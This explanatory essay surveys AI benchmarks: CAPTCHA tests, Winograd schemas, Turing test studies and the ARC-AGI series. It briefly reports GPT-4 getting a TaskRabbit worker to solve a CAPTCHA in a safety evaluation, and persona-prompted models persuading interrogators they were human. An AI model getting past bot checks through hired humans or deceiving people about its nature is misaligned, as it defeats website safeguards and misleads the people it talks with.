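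In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) dispute what those failures mean, arguing that several of the 27 types depend on animation or timed clicks, which a series of screenshots can't convey. This doesn't matter to a website owner, because a program that fails for this reason is still kept out. But for anyone measuring what models understand about space or motion, the low scores partly reflect the test harness, and a harness with video could change them quickly.

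*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle in June 2026. On static puzzles, where only the final answer counts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%. The five leading models all transcribed distorted text with at least 97% accuracy. For eight of the types, Song and colleagues then accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with a proper solution. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on those types. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under this check, with 45.0%, down from 71.3%. The main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how many people the check would turn away.

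The latest of these tests, TuringSpace, dates from November 2026. Ding and colleagues wrote 125 programs, each of which generates endless versions of one spatial task, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. The tasks have no time limit and screenshots show every clue, which addresses the team's objection to the earlier test. People solved 94.1% of the tasks in an average of 33 seconds, but only three people were tested. All three were co-authors who had not built or reviewed the tasks, and ordinary website visitors might do worse.

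GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% at medium reasoning effort. It reached 83.2% at its highest setting, though on only one of the three sets of puzzles. On that same set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.6% at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest, so a single score for a model can mean very little here.

| Test | Date | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | 93.3% | o3, 40.0% |
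| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February 2026 | 98.8% | GPT-5.2, 5.9% |
| HLL, static | June 2026 | – | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% |
| HLL, process checked | June 2026 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.0% |
| CaptchaArena | September 2026 | 94.1% | Qwen3.5-9B after training, 71.7% |
| TuringSpace | November 2026 | 94.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% |

The tests used different puzzles, harnesses and models, so the right-hand column does not show a trend. Designers can still find tasks on which people beat the best models, but the advantage on TuringSpace is already too small for gap amplification to be of much use. With people at 94.1% and a program at 74.1%, the formula gives about 115 rounds, or just over an hour of puzzles for each visitor. If the program's rate is 83.2%, it gives about 390 rounds, or three and a half hours.

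Agents also still get stuck on real websites. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) notes one such case in a security report that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to a news account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricted access to it could not pick the odd shape out of a set. It went over the same images until the puzzle expired. This single transcript doesn't show how often such models fail.

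### Was it win-win?

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs are the strongest evidence for the win-win claim. Reading damaged or unusual lettering is a useful skill, and general-purpose models now have it. Mori and Malik wrote their program in direct response to Yahoo's test, and they considered it significant progress in general text recognition. CAPTCHAs probably contributed less to later progress. Searles and colleagues attribute programs' improvement at solving them to advances in computer vision and machine learning, where researchers had many other reasons to work on recognising text and objects.

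The formal argument also supports a weaker claim than the slogan does. A program that passes Yahoo's test has solved the problem of reading words distorted in Yahoo's particular way. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted they had no proof that it could read words distorted in other ways, and they urged researchers to look for solutions that generalise.

TuringSpace directly tests whether training on CAPTCHAs improves a model's other skills. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 worked solutions to their puzzles, which raised its score on new ones from 1.6% to 33.1%. The model also improved on all seven of the other benchmarks they tried, including gains of 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms and 19.8 points on a test of locating objects and free space for robots. Training on ordinary CAPTCHAs did not carry over to new tasks as well. Two models that other teams had trained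 on them solved only 3.5% and 1.6% of the TuringSpace tasks. Training on CAPTCHAs can therefore be useful, but the benefit depends heavily on the puzzle and seems to be rather small for the ones websites have actually used.

Behavioural checks fit the claim worst. To get past the tick box, a program has to resemble a human visitor closely enough to pass as one to Google's software, an ability with little other use. These systems also fall outside the 2003 definition, which requires public code, because their operators keep the signals and scoring rules secret.

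Attackers can also avoid the AI problem by paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues describe CAPTCHA farms, sweatshop-like businesses whose workers solve puzzles on behalf of programs. In a well-known example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed a CAPTCHA to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, during a safety evaluation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human researcher had suggested and helped with the steps, which early press reports presented as the model's own initiative.

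When a worker at a CAPTCHA farm solves the puzzle, the test has correctly identified a human, but the spammer still gets the account. The website loses and nobody has solved an AI problem. The win-win argument doesn't cover this outcome because it assumes that a program can get through only by solving the puzzle itself. The argument describes what can happen when a designer chooses a useful problem and attackers have no cheaper way in, but it doesn't guarantee that result for CAPTCHAs as websites use them.

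### Why a website can start again

A broken CAPTCHA does less lasting damage than a broken cipher. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, so a method discovered twenty years from now can still expose it. A CAPTCHA only has to hold while the visitor answers it. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that a new program that solves the test can't affect anything the test protected before the program existed, and that the website can switch to a different problem.

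If a designer publishes a claim that machines can't read distorted words, one program that reads them permanently refutes it. The designer may propose a harder puzzle, but that is a new claim with its own date and doesn't make the old one true, just as changing the rules of Arimaa after Sharp won would not have made Syed's prediction true. A website that has changed its puzzle five times may be as well protected as before, even though its designers have been wrong five times about what would stay hard for machines.

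Changing the puzzle has also become less effective. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes results from a simulation in which the defender altered its images every month for a year. The solver kept learning as it worked and recovered every time. The defender only disguised familiar kinds of image, so an entirely new type of puzzle might last longer.

New types of CAPTCHA are hard to create because a program must be able to produce the puzzles and mark the answers without being able to solve them. This is easy with distorted words, since the program starts with the word and then distorts it. Von Ahn and colleagues also wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, partly for people who can't see or hear the usual puzzles. They couldn't build one because programs were about as good at understanding text as they were at writing it.

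## Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to need common sense

A test of understanding text is easier to build if people write the questions than if a program generates them. In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test with questions written by people as an alternative to the Turing test.

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that the test rewards deception. If the interrogator asks how tall it is, the machine has to invent a height or dodge the question. Conversation also makes dodging easy. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some people they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist may say little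 beyond encouraging the patient to go on. In the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test, judges had only five minutes, and the winning programs filled much of that time with jokes and canned small talk.

Levesque and colleagues also considered the CAPTCHA as a replacement. They rejected it because a program might learn to read distorted digits as well as people do and still be unable to do anything else.

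### One word changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Both contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the differing words determine which one it refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in a 1972 thesis.

The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader can work this out from knowing that when an object doesn't fit in a container, either the object is too big or the container is too small.

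The pairing defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The examiner uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so any rule that ignores the changed word scores 50% on average. On a 50-question test, a guesser's chance of reaching 90% is about two in a billion.

A program might still find the right answer by connecting the changed word with one of the nouns. Levesque and colleagues therefore ruled out a pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. In another sentence they replaced a racing car with a delivery truck, because texts often mention racing cars and speed together.

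They called the sentences that passed these checks "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much. They thought a program could beat guessing only by working out the situation, which would take knowledge of the world and reasoning. They expected successful programs to use explicit facts and rules for reasoning about them. A statistical method might succeed instead, they accepted, but they doubted it. They did not predict when a program would succeed, and wrote only that the challenge was far beyond the state of the art at the time.

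### The 2016 contest

Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% in two rounds. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published texts such as children's books. The second would use Winograd schemas, which are harder to write. The organisers tested their material on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*).

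Four teams entered six programs in the first Winograd schema contest in July 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, lists initial scores between 32% and 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input had affected three of the programs, all by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Once this was corrected, two of them scored 58%, or 35 out of 60. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that random answers would have scored 44%. The best result was about two standard errors above that, which is weak evidence of skill because it was the best of six.

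The only Winograd Schema Challenge ever held included no Winograd schemas, because nobody qualified for the second round. Nobody won the main prize or any of the three smaller ones for scores above 65%. Ortiz did not expect anyone to pass in 2018 either. According to the website Commonsense Reasoning, the organisers offered a contest that year, but it never took place, and Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship.

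### From guessing to 90% in three years

Researchers continued to test programs on 273 sentences that Davis and others had published. People had scored 92% on 143 of these. The table uses results that Kocijan, Davis and colleagues collected in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

| Year | System | Fine-tuned on similar problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | No | 57.1% |
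| 2018 | Small language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Programs built on explicit knowledge had trouble getting that knowledge into a usable form. One reasoning program solved 84% of the sentences when people prepared its input and background facts, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences.

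Language models avoid this problem by learning from ordinary text. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts hidden or upcoming words in an enormous collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A model that has learned how people describe packing will usually predict the next word of a sentence about luggage better than one that has not. To get a model's answer to a schema, researchers can replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the probabilities the model assigns. If "the trophy is too big" gets a higher probability than "the suitcase is too big", the model's answer is the trophy.

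Researchers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of solved examples of the task. The challenge's designers provided no such set because they saw no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas. Other researchers made their own, and RoBERTa reached 90.1% after fine-tuning on about 40,000 examples from a new test, WinoGrande.

If the pass mark is 90%, the challenge lasted about eight years from Levesque's proposal and three from the failed contest. The standard error on 273 sentences is 1.8 points, so RoBERTa's score was statistically indistinguishable from the human score of 92%.

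### WinoGrande, a larger and filtered version

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues asked whether machines' scores on Winograd schemas reflected common sense or accidental patterns in the questions. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk 40 cents for each pair of sentences and gave them random how-to articles as prompts, to keep the topics varied. The workers wrote about 77,000 questions. Three other people checked each one, and 53,000 passed.

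Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied a form of adversarial filtering. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers representing its features. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, to guess the right answers from these numbers, and tested each classifier on the remaining questions. A question became a candidate for removal if at least 75% of the guesses about it were right. They removed the 500 easiest candidates and repeated the process with new classifiers until there were fewer than 500 candidates.

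In one pair of sentences that the filter caught, William could climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was weak in one sentence and strong in the other. A classifier can match the negative word, "weak", with the less successful climber without knowing anything about climbing.

The filter left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0%, while the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many examples they had trained on. Other teams reached 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020, and a system called UNICORN scored 91.3% in early 2021, about 19 months after WinoGrande appeared.

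Kocijan and colleagues treat UNICORN's score as the end of the test, but it was still below the human baseline by about four standard errors on 1,767 test questions. UNICORN had also trained on WinoGrande's own examples. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 83.7%.

The filter also often removed one sentence from a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired questions at about a third, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. A rule that ignores the changed word can score only 50% on complete pairs, but that limit doesn't hold for unpaired questions. Some questions were also bad. One described the tables as round and the tablecloths as square, then asked which were square.

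### What had the programs learned?

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the original challenge, were among the five people who wrote the 2022 post-mortem. They concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, but had not adequately tested common sense. They thought the central mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine must too.

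In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to warn Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, given the right resources. In 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues obtained the 72.5% score.

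The post-mortem also draws on work by Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed the models' results to lenient scoring, leftover patterns in the questions and knowledge picked up from their training data. These factors explain the results to different degrees.

Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and "repair" goes with "roof" much more often than with "tree". But a program that answered all 37 correctly and guessed on the rest would average only 57%. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, so it must have answered at least 88% of the other 236 correctly.

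Contamination is a more serious worry, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the high scores. The sentences and their answers had been online for years, and Levesque and colleagues had called their questions Google-proof only on the assumption that nobody posted the answers. However, in June 2019 RoBERTa scored 89.0% on WNLI, another version of the challenge, whose 145 test questions came from an unpublished collection.

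There may also have been subtler correlations that no person would notice. RoBERTa's best score on the filtered WinoGrande questions was 11 points below its score on the original ones. This suggests it relied partly on such patterns, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the filter targeted features that RoBERTa had detected.

Lenient scoring also helped the models. If credit required getting both sentences of a pair right, a program that scored 90% on single sentences, with each mistake in a different pair, would score 80%. When Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring, the training and the form of the questions, the models' results dropped substantially. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis covered only fine-tuned models. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, which is harder to dismiss as a trick learned for one task, though its training data may have included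 some of the published sentences.

Most plausibly, models had become much better at interpreting pronouns, which took less common sense than the designers had supposed. Models that chose the right answer often could not identify the correct explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues wrote about models up to 2022, so their evidence does not show that current ones lack common sense.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that the result was still important. He says the inability to handle language flexibly had been one big obstacle to useful AI, and high scores on Winograd schemas showed that it was mostly gone. His colleague Tom Adamczewski objects that AI would have had little impact if progress had stopped there. Burnham replies that models at the level of GPT-4 would still have transformed parts of the economy. But GPT-4 came out more than three years after RoBERTa's result and could do far more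 than RoBERTa, which could fill in missing words but could not hold a conversation. The scores were a good sign that language ability was improving, but poor evidence that a model was already widely useful.

### A criterion for general AI

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande, pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. UNICORN passed the 90% mark in 2021, but a single system must meet all four criteria. GPT-4 was much more general, but its reported score of 87.5% was just below the threshold.

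An earlier Metaculus question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018), had a community forecast of 88.7. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous because no such contest took place. The forecast was close to the scores models achieved on published sentences, but forecasters could update their predictions until May 2020, after most of those results had appeared.

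*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for a machine's weaknesses and change tactics during the conversation, whereas a list of pronoun questions is fixed in advance.

### The Turing test in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since passed some versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games played by undergraduates and paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should judge the program to be the human about half the time.

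The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose each program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
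| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the people did. It seemed human half as often with the basic prompt, and GPT-4o did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s. The results therefore depended heavily on playing a part, as Levesque and colleagues had complained. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, so better-prepared interrogators would probably have caught more programs.

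Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that it is too early to say models have passed, because earlier studies did not follow Turing's instructions precisely. In their version, only one participant mistook the model for a person. However, they tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so their result doesn't contradict Jones and Bergen's.

The pass mark is also open to dispute. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% were a prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong about a machine as often as about a man pretending to be a woman.

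When passing means that judges do no better than chance, a small study makes it easier to pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a study in Finland with 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. But leaving out the undecided games, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 34% to 69%, so judges who could spot the machine two-thirds of the time might easily have produced the same result.

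Speech is still harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to recorded dialogues correctly identified 84% of those between a person and a machine. Written conversations also contain clues that a machine took part. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which was between two people, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time.

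Longer conversations with expert judges would be a tougher test than five minutes of small talk. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) have put the date at May 2029.

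## ARC-AGI, three versions of a test of learning new rules

All Winograd schemas have the same form, so developers could prepare a model for them by training it on thousands of similar sentences. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test for which preparation would help as little as possible. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he explained the theory behind it and introduced the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1.

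### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. The program may still be useless at everything else.

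He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system earns credit for each task that it learns to a given standard, and its intelligence is its average credit over a range of tasks:

credit = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from what the system practised. Other things being equal, a system that needs ten times as much prior information and experience as another gets a tenth of the credit.

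Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can compute. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute designed to keep the denominator roughly constant. Every solver sees the same few examples, and the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Children usually have these concepts before they are four.

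The substitute limits what a solver sees during the test but not what a model trained on beforehand. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles can therefore get the same score as a person with far less experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

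### One puzzle worked through

This invented puzzle is much smaller than a real one. The dots are empty cells and the numbers are colours.

```
            Input          Output
Example 1   1 . . . .      2 . . . .
            1 . 1 . .      2 . 1 . .
            1 . 1 . 1      2 . 1 . 1

Example 2   . . . . .      . . . . .
            . . 1 . .      . . 2 . .
            1 . 1 . 1      1 . 2 . 1

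Test        . . . . 1      ?
            1 . . . 1
            1 . 1 . 1
```

The rule "recolour the tallest bar" fits both examples, and in the test it means changing the right-hand bar to 2. The first example alone would also fit a rule that recolours the leftmost bar, or the bar that touches the top. Both of those rules fail on the second example, where the middle bar changes and nothing touches the top.

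The solver has to see each column of 1s as one object and compare heights, but doesn't need language or any facts about the world. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, typically with three examples. The solver must produce the whole output grid and gets two attempts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

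### How machines beat the first version

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. In this method, a programmer writes a library of simple operations, such as "find the separate objects", "pick the tallest" and "change its colour". The computer combines them in different orders and keeps any program that turns all the example inputs into the right outputs.

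Those three operations are enough for the bar puzzle, but the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of move sequences in Arimaa. A library of 100 operations gives a million programs of three steps and 10 billion of five. The search also fails if the library lacks an operation the puzzle requires. Even so, program search remained the main approach for another three years.

Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, although it was far better than GPT-3 at almost everything else. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the low scores much as Chollet's theory would, saying that these models retrieved and blended patterns from their training data and had little to retrieve for a puzzle with a new rule.

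Three methods then raised the scores by letting systems adapt to each puzzle. The first used a language model to improve program search. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, replacing blind combinations with plausible guesses. He scored 43% at a cost of $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Test-time training uses the examples in each new puzzle to adjust the model's internal numbers, which normally stay fixed once training ends. It often adds copies of the examples made by rotating the grids or swapping colours. For the bar puzzle, the software could hide one example's output, train the model to predict it, and repeat this with mirrored versions. This method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles in the foundation's 2024 contest.

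A tiny network called CompressARC took the idea further by starting from random numbers and training only on the puzzle it was solving. It needed about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By Chollet's definition, it may be more intelligent than some systems with much higher scores, because it starts with almost no earlier experience.

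The biggest jump came from reasoning models. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation, at about $4,500 per puzzle. A person solves a puzzle in about 30 seconds. A reasoning model can propose a rule in words, check it against the examples and revise it if it fails, which is a kind of program search that doesn't require anyone to write a library of operations. However, OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training data. A year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for about $12 per puzzle, mainly because it ran fewer attempts in parallel.

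ARC-AGI-1 therefore lasted just over five years if it counts as beaten at 85%, the score ARC Prize required for its grand prize. OpenAI could not claim that prize because the contest requires open-source programs that run offline on limited hardware. If the test counts as beaten only when a machine matches the two human testers, it lasted until June 2026 at the latest, when Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%.

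This history mostly supports the claim about what the puzzles required. Scores barely moved through years of larger models and more training text, then rose once systems could adapt during the test. According to the foundation's paper, ordinary language models without that ability still did poorly in March 2026. But o3's cost fits badly with defining intelligence as efficiency.

### A harder version lasts about a year

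ARC-AGI-2, launched on 24 March 2025, kept the grids and examples but made the rules harder to find by search or a short chain of thought. A puzzle might combine several rules, require the solver to apply them in order, or use symbols whose meaning must be worked out from the examples. ARC Prize reported that, at launch, language models without reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits.

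The foundation said the new puzzles were still easy for people, since at least two people had solved each one. But they took people about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as before.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
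| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

NVARC combined test-time training with hundreds of thousands of computer-generated examples. The company Poetiq put an existing model in a refinement loop, in which software repeatedly checks a proposed solution and prompts the model to improve it. Program search still solved some puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.3% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

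By June 2026, less than 15 months after launch, the best commercial model had passed both the 85% threshold and the average person's score of 66%. The 2026 figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Open-source programs took longer. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the fully private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

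The foundation suspects that models succeeded partly through heavy practice. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions and repeat the cycle millions of times. The model would then have seen many puzzles like the private ones, even if it had never seen the private ones themselves.

As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not name the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the practice puzzles had been online for years. It doesn't show that anyone trained the model on millions of imitations, or how much of the score came from practice.

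### Games without instructions

For the third version, released on 25 March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with simple video games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

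Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation made the other 110 harder and different from the public ones, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less. To check that games were novel, it asked whether a single program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. It also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels.

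The score measures action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. If people need h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a actions, the machine scores (h/a)² for that level. A machine that uses twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. A cap limits the bonus for using fewer actions than people. The foundation stops a machine once it has used five times as many actions as people, so the lowest score for finishing a level is 4%.

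Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

It has finished 80% of the levels but gets less than half the marks. Squaring the efficiency also lowers the scores of systems that use trial and error. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest had relied on trying as many actions as possible to find a solution by chance.

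The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

This standard is stricter than it sounds. ARC Prize (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that "Humans score 100%", meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would score that high. Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, but they would score zero on that level. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

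### From half a percent to nearly full marks

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It could have earned that score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games used to test commercial models.

In May the foundation examined 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models usually identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a rule for the game. They also misidentified unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. In one game Opus 4.7 finished the first level despite having wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

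Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

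The right-hand column exists because of a dispute about memory. After each move, the foundation's standard harness keeps the model's visible reply but discards its private reasoning, so an idea carries over to the next turn only if the model writes it in the reply. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages.

### OpenAI's harness study

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports that the model had to work out each game again after every move, because it could see its past moves and brief notes but not its earlier reasoning. In long games, it could no longer see its early moves either.

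They changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it when the conversation became too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With its reasoning retained, it spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent plans. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

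OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings on the score, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. It also tested its own model on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Some coverage compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 was tested on the private games. That comparison favors GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones with the same harness.

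Still, OpenAI's explanation probably accounts for some of the failures that the foundation had blamed on the models in May, because a player who forgets why a plan worked will have trouble figuring out the game.

Later results also fit this explanation. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at its low reasoning setting. A plausible reason is that without private reasoning, it wrote more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness preserved. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level.

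### Which harness is fair?

The foundation had good reason to distrust special software. It released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such a score can mean little. It also reported that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation held that a truly general system shouldn't need help made for the test, and that using one minimal interface allowed fair comparisons between companies.

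Other teams' results support that caution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program's predictions against past moves. But whenever a game scored below 80%, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, while the human testers got only one attempt.

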